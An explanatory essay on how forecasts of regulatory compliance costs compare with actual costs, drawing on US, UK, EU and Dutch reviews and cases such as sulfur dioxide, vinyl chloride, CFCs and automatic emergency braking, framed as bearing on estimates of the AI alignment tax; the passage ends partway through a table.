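# Forecast and actual costs of mandated safety features, and what they imply for the cost of AI alignment

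## What is a compliance cost estimate, and how can it be checked?

A compliance cost estimate is an estimate of what firms spend to meet a rule, such as a pollution limit or a requirement to put airbags in every car. Regulators and companies usually make these estimates before the rule takes effect, and some are far from the actual cost. For example, early industry forecasts put the cost of cutting sulfur dioxide from power plants under the US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 as high as $1,500 for each ton removed. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared that figure with the market price of a permit to emit one ton, which by then was about $150.

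The alignment tax is the extra cost, lost performance or delay of making an AI system aligned (reliably acting as its developers intend) compared with the unaligned alternative. Forecasting it is much like estimating the cost of a regulation that no firm has yet had to meet. A forecast of a large alignment tax may need to be lowered, but only if forecasts of this kind usually turn out too high.

The $1,500 forecast for sulfur dioxide was the top of an industry range, not the government's figure. The cost per ton also came in below the official forecast, but Harrington and colleagues rated the official forecast of total cost for the program's first phase as accurate. To sort out such cases, economists distinguish an ex ante estimate, a cost forecast made before a rule takes effect, from an ex post cost, which researchers measure or estimate after firms have complied. They also ask who made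 the forecast and which cost it covered.

### Who makes the forecasts, and who checks them

In the United States, the agency that writes a rule also makes the official forecast of its cost. Examples are the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and, for workplaces, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Since 1981, executive orders have required agencies to publish a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out expected costs and benefits, for their larger rules, broadly those that affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, reviews these analyses. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) described the Clinton-era order behind this system as still in effect in December 2025, but practice has changed. Cordes (2026), a peer reviewer of the draft revision of the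 government's guidance on how to do the analysis, recounts that the government rescinded the revised version in January 2025. An October 2025 memo cut the time for reviewing deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28.

Companies also forecast costs, often through a trade association that hires a consultant. The car industry hired Sierra Research to estimate the cost of low-emission vehicle standards. Official forecasts also rely partly on industry. Firms know their own plants better than any regulator does, so agencies take much of their data from them, and EPA's contractors often hire former industry employees as experts. Suppliers can have a different interest from the firms that must comply. For example, du Pont held patents on several promising substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerants and solvents that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the CFC phaseout as a chance to gain market share.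 Advocacy groups comment on costs less often. A study of EPA's 1970s water pollution rules, cited by Harrington and colleagues, found that industry supplied virtually all the comments on specifics such as predicted costs, while environmental groups commented seldom and in general terms.

Hardly anyone checks compliance cost forecasts against what happened. Every administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to reassess existing rules, but *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) found that these reviews rarely include an after-the-fact analysis of costs and benefits. Such an analysis takes scarce staff time, and its result may embarrass the agency. Outside researchers have difficulty checking forecasts because firms' costs are largely confidential, according to *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*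 (Morgenstern, 2018). OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005) covered 47 federal rules, issued between 1975 and 1996, for which its staff, reviewers and commenters could find both a forecast and a later estimate. OMB had reviewed more than 1,100 major rules since 1980, and it put the share with any check at under a tenth, although the two periods do not match.

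Researchers tend to check the rules that have good data, so the checked rules are not a random sample. Of the 28 peer-reviewed studies that Fraas and colleagues collected, 11 concern the sulfur dioxide program, in large part because power plants report detailed figures to federal agencies. Researchers at Resources for the Future, the Washington research institute where Harrington and his co-authors worked, later tried to reduce this selection bias by studying whole classes of rules, but gave up the plan because they did not have enough data. Expert memory is not much of a substitute. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 specialists, and some were sure that detailed evidence existed for particular rules. For several of those rules, the team could find none.

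### What counts as a cost

Compliance cost here means what regulated firms spend to meet a rule. Social cost is the value of everything society gives up because of the rule, including products that nobody develops and time that managers would have spent on something else. Harrington and colleagues adapted a taxonomy that orders costs from most to least obvious, and noted which ones agencies normally include in their forecasts.

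| Kind of cost | Examples | In agency forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance spending, private and public | Equipment; operation and maintenance | Yes |
| Government administration | Monitoring; enforcement | Rarely |
| Other direct costs | Legal work; waiting time; effects on worker health; changed maintenance of other equipment | Sometimes |
| Other direct costs that are harder to observe | Diverted management attention; disrupted production | No |
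| Effects through the wider economy | Product substitution; discouraged investment; slower innovation | No |
| Transition costs | Unemployment; plant closures | Sometimes |

Some entries in a compliance cost estimate can be negative. Computerized fuel injection helped cars meet emission standards and also saved fuel, and EPA's analysts subtracted the fuel savings from the cost.

It is hard to say how much these omissions matter. Models of the whole American economy suggest that the long-run social cost of regulation exceeds direct compliance spending by 30 to 50 percent. But nobody has tested those models against real outcomes, and Harrington and colleagues expect the wider effects to be negligible for a rule confined to one industry. Estimates of the hidden costs inside firms vary even more. Economists have tried to infer these costs from how much a firm's total costs rise with each dollar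 of reported pollution spending. One study of steelmaking found a rise of as much as $12. Another, covering 11 industries, found a rise of 80 cents, which would mean that savings elsewhere in the plant more than offset the hidden costs.

A forecast can therefore estimate compliance cost accurately and still be a poor guide to social cost. Checking it requires a later measurement that covers the same items. Two ex post studies of the low-emission vehicle standard reached very different figures, mainly because they treated indirect costs differently.

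Both kinds of estimate also need a baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. An agency making a forecast has to model what will happen with and without the rule. A researcher looking back can observe what happened with the rule but still has to estimate what would have happened without it, so an ex post cost is also an estimate. (One of OMB's peer reviewers objected to the word "validation" partly for this reason.) In the sulfur dioxide case, railroad deregulation made it easier to ship low-sulfur coal east. This and other developments unrelated to the rule would have cut emissions by about two million tons anyway, which the forecasters had not foreseen. Researchers sometimes build the baseline from firms that a rule does not cover, but those firms may also change their behavior if they compete with firms it does cover.

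### Unit cost and total cost

Unit cost is the cost per car, per plant or per ton of pollution removed. Total cost is the unit cost multiplied by the number of units affected, so an error in either number can make a forecast of total cost wrong.

Take an invented rule that requires a filter on factory boilers. The agency expects 400 boilers to need one at $50,000 each, for a total of $20 million. Each filter keeps 10 tons of soot out of the air over its life, which makes 4,000 tons in all, at $5,000 a ton. Three possible outcomes stand beside the forecast here:

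| | Forecast | Fewer boilers | Cheaper filter, more boilers | Cheaper filter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers fitted | 400 | 200 | 800 | 400 |
| Cost per filter | $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Total cost | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Tons removed | 4,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost per ton | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

Suppose that half the boilers turn out to have had filters already. The agency estimated the price of a filter correctly but forecast twice the true total cost. The rule also removes half as much soot as forecast. If each ton avoided is worth $8,000, the rule's benefits fall from $32 million to $16 million, and benefits minus costs fall from $12 million to $6 million. The cost per ton avoided is unchanged. The arithmetic is the same if half the factory owners ignore the rule, except that the air then stays dirtier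 than the agency intended.

A forecast can also get the total cost right and the unit cost wrong. If the filter costs half as much as expected but twice as many boilers need one, the agency's total is exactly right, but each ton costs half the predicted amount. A reader who checked only the total would miss this error.

When people say that regulators overestimate costs, they usually mean the case in the last column, where the filter is cheaper and nothing else changes. That case has the same $10 million total as the one with fewer boilers, but it delivers all 4,000 tons. Whether a forecast is too high can also depend on the unit. Harrington and colleagues construct a case in which the same forecast is too high per plant, too low per ton and correct in total.

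### Measuring the cost afterwards

The most direct method is to survey firms or examine their accounts. Firms know what they spent, but not always how much of it was due to a rule. A plant that installs pollution controls while modernizing a production line has one bill for both, and in several of its own case studies EPA (2014) had difficulty separating the spending a rule required from other investment made at the same time. Coverage is also a problem. For a rule on the coating of new cars, researchers had to design their own survey, which covered nine plants. The Census Bureau's old survey of pollution spending reached far more firms but did not break the spending down by rule.

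Prices can be used to estimate costs that firms keep confidential. Where a rule creates tradable permits, the permit price approximates marginal cost, the cost of removing one more ton. It can be well below the average cost if plants have already paid for expensive equipment, which is one reason to be careful with the $150 permit. In the first phase of the sulfur dioxide program, plants spent heavily on scrubbers, which remove the gas from exhaust, and also cut emissions early to save permits for later. Harrington and colleagues say this is why the total cost was close to the forecast although the cost per ton was not. Speculation can also raise a permit price. Credits under EPA's renewable fuel rule traded in 2013 and 2014 at prices that implied costs as much as 1,400 percent above the agency's estimate, but Morgenstern treats those prices as an upper bound that probably included some speculation.

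Where there are no permits, researchers can compare the product's price before and after the rule, but prices change for other reasons too. After EPA cut the lead allowed in gasoline, world oil prices collapsed, which obscured any effect of the rule on gasoline prices. Producers may also absorb part of the cost in lower profits or shift it to other products. And prices don't measure quality. One study found that five kinds of household appliance cost less than the Department of Energy had forecast when it set efficiency standards for them. But owners of front-loading washing machines later won compensation for mold damage, and Morgenstern suspects that the study undercounted what those machines cost to run and maintain.

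A third method, used for cars, is the teardown study. Engineers buy the finished vehicle, dismantle it and price each part that is there for safety, adding labor and a markup for overhead and profit. They don't need access to the maker's accounts, and the method suits features that appear in large numbers of nearly identical vehicles. But the estimate covers research and redesign only through the assumed markup, and it leaves out any loss of performance. The engineers must also decide which parts the maker would have fitted without the rule, which is the baseline problem again. Environmental economists use a similar method, building up a cost component by component. Fraas and colleagues found that such studies typically do not control for outside influences and often rely on expert opinion; one, on locomotive emissions, relied mainly on a single industry expert.

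An exact match between forecast and outcome is too much to expect from measurements this rough. Harrington and colleagues call a forecast accurate if the ex post cost falls within the forecast's own error bounds, or within 25 percent of the forecast where the agency gave a single figure. The $20 million forecast for boiler filters would count as accurate if the actual cost were anywhere from $15 million to $25 million. OMB adopted the 25 percent band for its 47 rules, conceding that it was arbitrary but calling it "a very demanding standard" for forecasts of this type. An agency that publishes a wide range can pass the test more easily than one that gives a single figure.

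The accuracy of a forecast can depend on which version of the rule it is checked against, and a tolerance band can't settle which version to use. In 1986 EPA banned dinoseb, a pesticide, and predicted that peanut farmers would lose about $70 million in the first year from lower yields. It then gave farmers in several southern states emergency permission to use another chemical, paraquat, and the ban saved them roughly $400,000 a year. Harrington and colleagues classed the total cost as overestimated. OMB classed it as underestimated, arguing that nobody had counted the yields lost by switching to paraquat, and that EPA had granted the exemption because the original ban was turning out to have a worse balance of costs and benefits than forecast.

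## How often did regulators overestimate costs?

Dinoseb is one entry in a much longer list. Since 1980 researchers have sorted batches of rules by whether the cost forecast was too high, too low or about right, and overestimates have usually come out ahead. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, went through ten such reviews and found none in which underestimates were the more common error. Even so Simpson, an economist at EPA, doubted that the reviews prove regulators biased. (Two of the ten cover forecasts by industry, which are a separate matter.)

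### American reviews, 1980 to 2009

The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett did the first review for EPA in 1980. It compared the agency's forecasts of capital spending under five 1970s rules with what companies reported spending from 1974 to 1977. EPA's forecast was too high for three of the five. The forecasts ranged from 26 percent below reported spending to 156 percent above it. Harrington and colleagues doubted these figures because the consultants relied partly on the Census Bureau survey that did not separate spending by rule.

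In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory agency of Congress, examined eight rules on workplace hazards that OSHA issued between 1974 and 1989. OSHA's forecast was higher than the actual cost in every case where the office had numbers to compare. In two industries, the office suspected that the rule had saved firms money, because they found more efficient ways to work while looking for safer ones.

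Harrington and colleagues included the office's comparisons in a larger sample. They counted a rule if an agency with expertise in cost analysis had forecast its cost and someone, usually an academic, had later made a fairly detailed estimate of what firms spent. They left out industry forecasts. Their 1999 working paper covers 25 rules, including four from California and three from other countries. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

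The journal version, published in 2000, covers 28 rules. Harrington and colleagues found the forecast too high for 14 of them and too low for 3. The share of overestimates rose only from 48 to 50 percent, but the ratio of overestimates to underestimates rose from 2:1 to nearly 5:1. Adding three rules can't halve the number of underestimates, so the team must also have reclassified or dropped at least three of the earlier underestimates. With samples this small, a few judgment calls can change how lopsided the record looks.

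The counts above are for total cost. Both versions also report results for unit cost, which secondhand summaries tend to omit. EPA's and OSHA's unit-cost forecasts were often accurate, and when they missed, they were too low about as often as too high. But for rules that use economic incentives, such as tradable permits, the forecasts were consistently too high. For other rules, the agencies in this sample more often got the quantity wrong than overestimated the unit cost, as with the boilers that already had filters, so they probably overestimated the benefits too.

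OMB's 2005 review found a much smaller imbalance. It had comparable cost figures from before and after for 40 rules. The forecast was too high for 16 of them, too low for 12 and accurate for 12. The review covered 47 rules in total. EPA had issued 18, OSHA 13, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, 8. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had issued the rest.

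Simpson also describes two reviews of consumer products. In 2002 Anderson and Sherwood compared forecast and actual price increases for six EPA fuel rules and eleven vehicle emission standards, and found most forecasts were too high. In 2009 Dale and colleagues studied efficiency standards for appliances such as refrigerators and air conditioners. They statistically separated the effect of the standards from the effects of larger production runs, general technical progress and increased competition, and found that the forecasts were still generally too high.

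### European reviews

European regulators also seem to have usually overestimated costs, although the samples are tiny. In 2006, a British team led by MacLeod applied the 25 percent band to eight UK rules. The forecast was too high for five, too low for two and about right for one. In the same year, Oosterhuis and colleagues looked at six European Union directives and found usable forecasts for five. Four of those forecasts were at least double the later estimate, and the fifth was about right.

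Dutch forecasts were more accurate. In 1989 Jantzen, a consultant to the environment ministry, forecast what eight regulations in the first national environmental plan would cost. The Dutch public health and environment institute estimated the actual costs about twelve years later. Five of the eight forecasts were too high, but only one was as much as double the actual cost. The eight forecasts totaled slightly over €12 billion, which was 13 percent too high. Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the unusually good statistics and studies available in the Netherlands.

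### Reviews since 2014

Much of the earlier work re-sorted existing studies. EPA then commissioned new ones from its own economists. *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations* (Kopits, McGartland and colleagues, 2014) describes four case studies of five regulations, which used a common framework to make their results comparable. Data were scarce. For a rule on air and water pollution from pulp and paper mills, capital costs were 55 percent below the forecast, but the researchers had no figures for running costs. A second rule for pulp mills let each mill meet one overall limit instead of a limit for every unit, and about a quarter of the mills did so, at capital costs roughly 25 percent below the forecast. EPA probably also overestimated what California strawberry growers would lose without methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, but probably underestimated the cost of cleaner engines for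 some types of locomotive. The researchers could not tell whether EPA had overestimated or underestimated the cost of its rule on arsenic in drinking water. EPA concluded that the case studies provided too little evidence to generalize about its forecasts.

Morgenstern summarized nine further case studies from Resources for the Future, with 34 comparisons in total, and reported a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Twelve of the comparisons concern costs, and of these, 10 forecasts were too high and 2 too low, which looks like more than a slight tendency. But at least nine of the ten overestimates come from two studies. One, on efficiency standards for household appliances, credits the standards with every gain beyond the government's forecast, including any that general technical progress would have brought anyway. The other covers a loan program for sewage treatment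 plants in four states, where the amounts requested may be a poor measure of cost. Both underestimates concern EPA rules. The 22 comparisons of benefits are more evenly spread, with 10 forecasts too high, 6 too low and 6 accurate.

*A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton 2023) is the most careful review and generalizes the least. It surveys 28 peer-reviewed studies covering 13 EPA rules. The earlier working paper, which assesses the evidence rule by rule, found usable evidence on total cost for only three rules. EPA's forecast was probably too high for two of them. For the third, the sulfur dioxide program, later studies estimated the cost in 1995 and 1996 at $700 million to $900 million a year, within EPA's forecast of $700 million to $1.5 billion.

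Eight rules had evidence on unit cost. EPA probably overestimated that cost for four of them and underestimated it for two, and the other two cases were unclear. For some other rules, the only evidence was the price of a product or permit. In two of these cases, both about motor fuel, prices suggest the forecast was too low. Fraas and colleagues declined to say whether EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low.

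The main counts are these:

| Review | Rules or comparisons | Too high | Too low | Accurate or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 (capital cost) | 5 | 3 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999 (total cost) | 25 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 (total cost) | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| MacLeod and colleagues, 2006 (UK) | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
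| Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2006 (EU) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Dutch environmental plan | 8 | 5 | at most 3 | at most 3 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 (costs only) | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 (total cost) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraas and colleagues, 2021 (unit cost) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

### Overlap, selection and rough measurements

Many of the rows share rules, so adding up the columns would count some rules more than once. The two versions of the Harrington paper use largely the same sample. OMB took nine of its cases from that paper and 13 of its 18 EPA rules from an unpublished study. All five rules from EPA's case studies are among the 13 that Fraas and colleagues reviewed, as are the two EPA rules in Morgenstern's cost comparisons. The sulfur dioxide program appears in three of the reviews. The British study isn't fully separate either, since Harrington and Morgenstern were among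 its authors.

The rules are not a random sample either. Researchers favor rules with good data, and they may also pick high-profile rules, rules whose cost forecasts were far off, or rules that let firms trade permits, which Simpson calls one of economists' "favorite hobby horses". Seven of the 13 rules in the Fraas survey let firms average, bank or trade their obligations. If the Harrington finding about incentive rules holds generally, a sample with so many such rules will make overestimates look more common than they are.

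Selection can also hide overestimates. A rule that never takes effect has no ex post cost, so nobody can check its forecast. If agencies drop proposals that look too expensive, some of the worst overestimates are never checked, and underestimated rules are overrepresented among those that survive. Harrington and colleagues describe a similar effect in public works, where planners pick the components with the lowest estimates and so tend to pick ones they have underpriced. They see no reason in principle why the same effect should not occur in regulation. Nobody has measured which kind of selection is stronger.

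The quality of the ex post figures is also a concern. Anderson and Sherwood used price changes as a stand-in for cost, which makes an accurate forecast look too high whenever firms absorb part of the cost. Fraas and colleagues write that some earlier reviews used forecasts where they needed ex post figures. In their own survey, they scored the evidence on each rule out of 15 for the quality of its data and analysis. The evidence on total cost scored between 8 and 10 for the sulfur dioxide program and between 5 and 7 for the other two rules.

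### Can unbiased forecasts be too high most of the time?

Simpson points out that even without these problems, finding that most forecasts were too high would not prove bias. In statistics, forecasts are unbiased if they are right on average, and they can be right on average even if most are too high.

Suppose ten rules look the same in advance, but nine will cost $60 million each and one will cost $460 million. The average is $100 million, so an unbiased agency forecasts $100 million for each. A reviewer using the 25 percent band would later record nine overestimates and one underestimate, even though the ten forecasts add up to the right total.

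Regulatory costs could well have this lopsided shape. When unit cost and quantity are both uncertain, there is a small chance that both are high, which makes the total cost very large. In Simpson's example, each factor is equally likely to take any value between zero and one. The average product is 0.25, but about 60 percent of outcomes fall below it. Innovation could have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally fail at great expense.

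Skew explains some of these counts better than others. In Simpson's simple case, about 60 percent of the errors would be overestimates. OMB counted 16 overestimates and 12 underestimates, or 57 percent overestimates, so mild skew alone could account for its result. The Harrington working paper counted 12 and 6, or 67 percent, which is not far from 60 percent for a sample of that size. The journal version counted 14 and 3, or 82 percent, which is harder to attribute to skew of this kind. That result would require a more extreme distribution, a real tendency to forecast too high, or an unlucky sample.

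### Why averaging the ratios exaggerates the error

Some summaries go beyond counting and divide each forecast by the actual cost, then average the results. An average above one seems to show that regulators guess high. Simpson shows that it would come out above one even if they did not. His example, adapted here to two rules, has an agency that forecasts $100 million for each:

| | Forecast | Actual cost | Forecast divided by actual |
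|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | $100 million | $50 million | 2.00 |
| Rule B | $100 million | $150 million | 0.67 |
| Both rules | $200 million | $200 million | 1.00 |

The agency's forecast was $50 million too high for one rule and $50 million too low for the other, so its total was right. But the ratios of forecast to actual cost, 2.00 and 0.67, average 1.33, which a careless reader would report as a 33 percent overestimate.

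This happens because the ratio can grow without limit when a rule costs less than expected, but can only shrink toward zero when it costs more. If rule A had cost $10 million and rule B $190 million, the total forecast would still be right, but the ratios would be 10 and 0.53, and their average would be about 5.3. A single rule that cost almost nothing can dominate the average for a whole sample. If a rule ends up saving firms money, as the Office of Technology Assessment suspected of some OSHA rules, the ratio turns negative and becomes meaningless.

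Dividing actual cost by forecast cost instead gives 0.5 and 1.5 in the first example, which average to 1. Comparing total actual cost with total forecast cost also works here, but in a real sample the few most expensive rules would determine the result.

### Inaccuracy is easier to show than bias

Simpson's alternative was to plot actual cost against forecast cost for many rules and fit a straight line. If forecasts are unbiased, the line should pass through zero with a slope of one, so that each extra dollar of forecast cost goes with an extra dollar of actual cost. The test needs total costs, in numbers, from before and after. Dozens of published cases shrank to 18 that qualified: eight Dutch, six American, three British and one Canadian. Only one of them was an EPA rule. The fitted line was

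actual cost = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast cost

with a standard error of 0.132 on the first number and 0.084 on the second. Both lie within one standard error of the values that unbiased forecasts would give, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

However, the test is too weak to show that regulators did not overestimate costs. With errors of that size, the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope runs from about 0.77 to 1.13, so the test could easily have missed a tendency for actual costs to be a fifth below forecast. Eight of the 18 cases also come from the unusually accurate Dutch plan. Simpson calls the 18 a convenience sample, suggests that rules with such good records may have had better forecasts, and warns against making much of the result.

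He is more confident that the forecasts are inaccurate. Across the 18 rules, they ranged from about a fifth of the actual cost to more than eleven times as much. The Fraas survey also found large errors with no clear direction. For 10 of its 13 rules, firms complied differently than EPA had expected, but Fraas and colleagues could tell in only three cases whether this raised or lowered the cost.

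An agency could not fix errors like these by lowering all its forecasts. If it cut every forecast by 20%, the worst overestimate among Simpson's 18 would still be about nine times the actual cost, and the worst underestimate would fall from a fifth of the actual cost to a sixth.

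## Did industry forecasts exaggerate costs, and was it deliberate?

The reviews above mostly covered official forecasts. Many of the best-known overestimates came from industry, including the forecast of $1,500 a ton for sulfur dioxide. But most of the evidence on industry forecasts comes from individual cases, which advocates tend to choose because the error was large.

Readers can also easily attribute a forecast to industry when it came from government. When EPA was preparing stricter air quality standards in the 1990s, industry opponents cited a cost of $60 billion, while EPA estimated $6 billion to $8 billion. Goodstein and Hodges (*The American Prospect*, 1997) traced the $60 billion figure to a staff member of the White House's Council of Economic Advisers.

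### Vinyl chloride, cotton dust and CFCs

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that workers at one of its plants had died of a rare liver cancer. OSHA, which then allowed 500 parts per million in workplace air, proposed allowing no detectable amount. The plastics industry's trade association responded with a study by the consultants Arthur D. Little, which estimated that the proposal could eliminate $65 billion to $90 billion of production and up to 2.2 million jobs. OSHA's consultants expected compliance to cost about $1 billion. OSHA set the final limit at one part per million, and the Office of Technology Assessment later estimated the actual cost at about a quarter of OSHA's estimate.

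The $90 billion estimate was several hundred times the actual cost, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The industry study assumed that production would stop, and it counted the losses of the many businesses that used the plastic. It also covered the original proposal, which was stricter than the final rule. The industry's mistake was to say that firms could not comply. A federal appeals court noted in 1975 that companies had said much the same about a temporary limit of 50 parts per million, then made large improvements within weeks.

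OSHA's overestimate is easier to interpret, because the forecast and the outcome both measure compliance cost. In *Applying Cost-Benefit Analysis to Past Decisions*, Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey (2004) use the vinyl chloride rule as one of three cases in which they think a cost-benefit test would have given the wrong answer. Advocacy groups also like to cite the case. A paper written for the consumer group Public Citizen, which Ruttenberg (2002) submitted in *Comments on Draft Report to Congress*, cites OSHA's vinyl chloride analysis in its opening lines. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) has nearly the same opening, so the two are not independent evidence. Both openings criticize OSHA's forecast, not the industry's.

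For cotton dust, which causes a chronic lung disease in textile workers, the industry's forecast was lower than the government contractor's. The contractor estimated that the 1978 OSHA standard would cost about $1.1 billion, while consultants for the textile industry estimated $543 million, although the two studies made different assumptions. The Supreme Court described both figures when it upheld the standard in 1981. OSHA had treated the industry's figure as the more realistic, but even that was probably too high. The Office of Technology Assessment found that actual spending was well under half of OSHA's forecast, partly because mills were replacing old machines with faster ones that also gave off less dust.

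CFCs are the best-studied of the three cases. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987. *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (Hammitt, 2000) compares cost forecasts published shortly before and after that date with estimates based on later market prices. The limits made CFCs scarce, so the rise in their price approximates the marginal cost of reducing their use, much as a permit price does. The early forecasts were too high for some of the compounds but not all.

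Hammitt's marginal costs don't show what the whole phaseout cost. The 1987 treaty required only a cut by half, and governments later agreed to end production in rich countries by 1996. Shortly before that deadline, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The High Cost Of Cool* forecast a cost of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The institute is a think tank that generally opposes regulation, so this was not an industry forecast either. The forecast is also a total, so it can't be checked against Hammitt's marginal costs.

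### Why a firm's forecast may be too high

Firms have a motive to exaggerate the cost of a proposed rule, because a high figure can help to weaken, delay or stop it. They also have the opportunity, because regulators depend on firms for much of their cost data and outsiders can rarely show that a figure was wrong. If an error comes to light years later, the firm suffers little for it.

But a firm's honest forecast can also be too high. Suppose a factory owner knows one way to meet a proposed rule, which would cost $20 million. Engineers could find a method that costs $12 million, but the search would cost $3 million. The owner thinks the rule has a one-in-four chance of taking effect, so the expected saving from the search is a quarter of $8 million, or $2 million, less than the search would cost. The owner therefore doesn't search, and truthfully tells the agency that compliance would cost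 $20 million. Once the rule is final, the $8 million saving is certain, so the owner pays for the search and complies for a total of $15 million. The forecast was a third higher than the actual cost.

A less honest owner might have told the agency $30 million. Someone who later compared the forecast with the outcome would see that the forecast was twice the actual cost, but could not tell that $5 million of the error came from ignorance and $10 million from exaggeration. In a case between ignorance and exaggeration, an owner who suspects that a cheap method exists may put off looking for it, because finding it during the comment period would weaken the argument against the rule.

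Exaggeration has limits, because equipment suppliers may contradict a high figure and an agency that expects inflated figures can discount them. But discounting may lead an honest firm to inflate its estimate to compensate.

### Firms that gain from a low estimate

Some firms want a rule because they can comply with it more cheaply than their competitors and so may gain from it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Such a firm would do better to forecast a low cost. Harrington and colleagues suggest du Pont, which had patents on CFC substitutes, as a possible example. If du Pont did push forecasts down, Hammitt still found early overestimates.

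Firms' incentive to exaggerate costs also depends on the type of rule. In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel showed that firms would want to understate their costs if the regulator planned to charge a fee for each ton of pollution, and to overstate them if it planned to issue tradable permits. In both cases the regulator uses the firms' reports to choose a level of pollution at which removing one more ton would cost as much as the harm it prevents.

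In an invented example, an industry emits 10,000 tons a year. Removing the first ton costs $40, and the cost of removing another ton rises by $10 for every thousand tons removed. The harm from the last ton emitted is $10 for every thousand tons in the air. With accurate reports, the regulator aims for emissions of 7,000 tons and a price of $70 a ton, because at that level removing another ton costs as much as the harm it prevents. If the firms all overstate their cost by $40 a ton, the regulator aims for 9,000 tons and a price of $90. If they understate it by $40, the regulator aims for 5,000 tons and a price of $50.

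Under a fee, the regulator sets the price and firms decide how much to emit, so they want the low price that comes from understating. Under permits, the regulator sets the quantity and sells the permits at whatever price the market will bear. Firms then want the plentiful permits that come from overstating. Their annual bills, including both pollution control and payments to the regulator, would be:

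| What firms report | Fee | Permits | Permits with a buyback |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 a ton too low | $495,000 | $775,000 | $775,000 |
| Accurate cost | $655,000 | $655,000 | $655,000 |
| $40 a ton too high | $775,000 | $495,000 | $775,000 |

The last column shows Kwerel's solution. The regulator sells permits and promises to pay firms for any they leave unused, at the price implied by their cost reports. If firms overstate their costs, they still get more permits, but the promised payment keeps the price at $90, so they gain nothing from the extra supply. Understating costs makes permits scarce, so firms do best by reporting truthfully.

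Kwerel's argument fits the official record in one respect, since forecasts consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that use economic incentives. But agencies, not firms, made those forecasts, and unforeseen cheaper methods could produce the same pattern. Kwerel's model also assumes that regulators set a fee or a number of permits directly from firms' reports, which they seldom do.

### What agencies gain from high and low forecasts

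An agency that wants its rule adopted has a reason to forecast a low cost, but regulated firms limit how much it can understate that cost. Harrington and colleagues contrast regulation with public works, where an agency and its contractors both want the project to grow and would rather not draw attention to rising costs. Under regulation, the companies that must pay for a rule usually complain in public if it costs more than the agency said.

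A high forecast can also help the agency that issues it. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs even on a pessimistic estimate, opponents have less to attack in court. The agency can publish that estimate and still argue that the real cost will be lower. Carol Browner, who ran EPA in the 1990s, did this with the air quality standards. According to Goodstein and Hodges, she publicly disavowed her agency's estimate of $6 billion to $8 billion and argued that industry would find a cheaper way to comply.

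When an agency wants to repeal a rule, a high cost estimate starts to help its case, because the rule's cost becomes the saving from repeal. In July 2025, for example, EPA proposed to repeal its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and said repeal would save Americans $54 billion a year.

A claim like this can repeat the errors of the original forecast. In the earlier example, the agency expected the boiler filters to cost $20 million, but they cost $10 million because each filter was cheaper than expected. If the agency repeals the rule and reuses its old forecast, it will claim twice the possible saving. If the owners have already bought the filters, repeal can save only future running and replacement costs.

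Agencies also claim savings from delays. In November 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed giving carmakers more time to meet a 2024 rule on crash data recorders. The technical requirements would stay the same, but PolicyRisk's *Cars to Snitch More Crash Secrets by 2028* reports that the agency projected cost savings from the delay. By contrast, when NHTSA proposed a delay to seat belt anchorage tests for heavy vehicles, it said that compliance costs "would simply be delayed", according to FreightWaves' *OEMs win one in DC*.

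Both treatments can be right. A car built during a delay never gets the extra equipment, so its buyer saves money but goes without the protection. A delay mostly postpones the one-time expense of retesting a design. A claimed saving is hard to judge without knowing which kind of cost it covers.

### The dispute over automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In May 2024 NHTSA required such systems on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Its demanding tests require a car to avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to avoid pedestrians, including in the dark.

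GAO, the congressional audit office, reports NHTSA's estimate of the cost as $354.06 million a year in 2020 dollars. Americans buy roughly 15 to 16 million new light vehicles a year, so this comes to about $23 each. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, surveyed its members and put the cost of making current systems comply at $200 to $4,200 per vehicle. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) rejected that estimate in November 2024. The two sides made different assumptions:

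| | NHTSA | Carmakers |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure describes | An average over all new vehicles | A range of survey answers |
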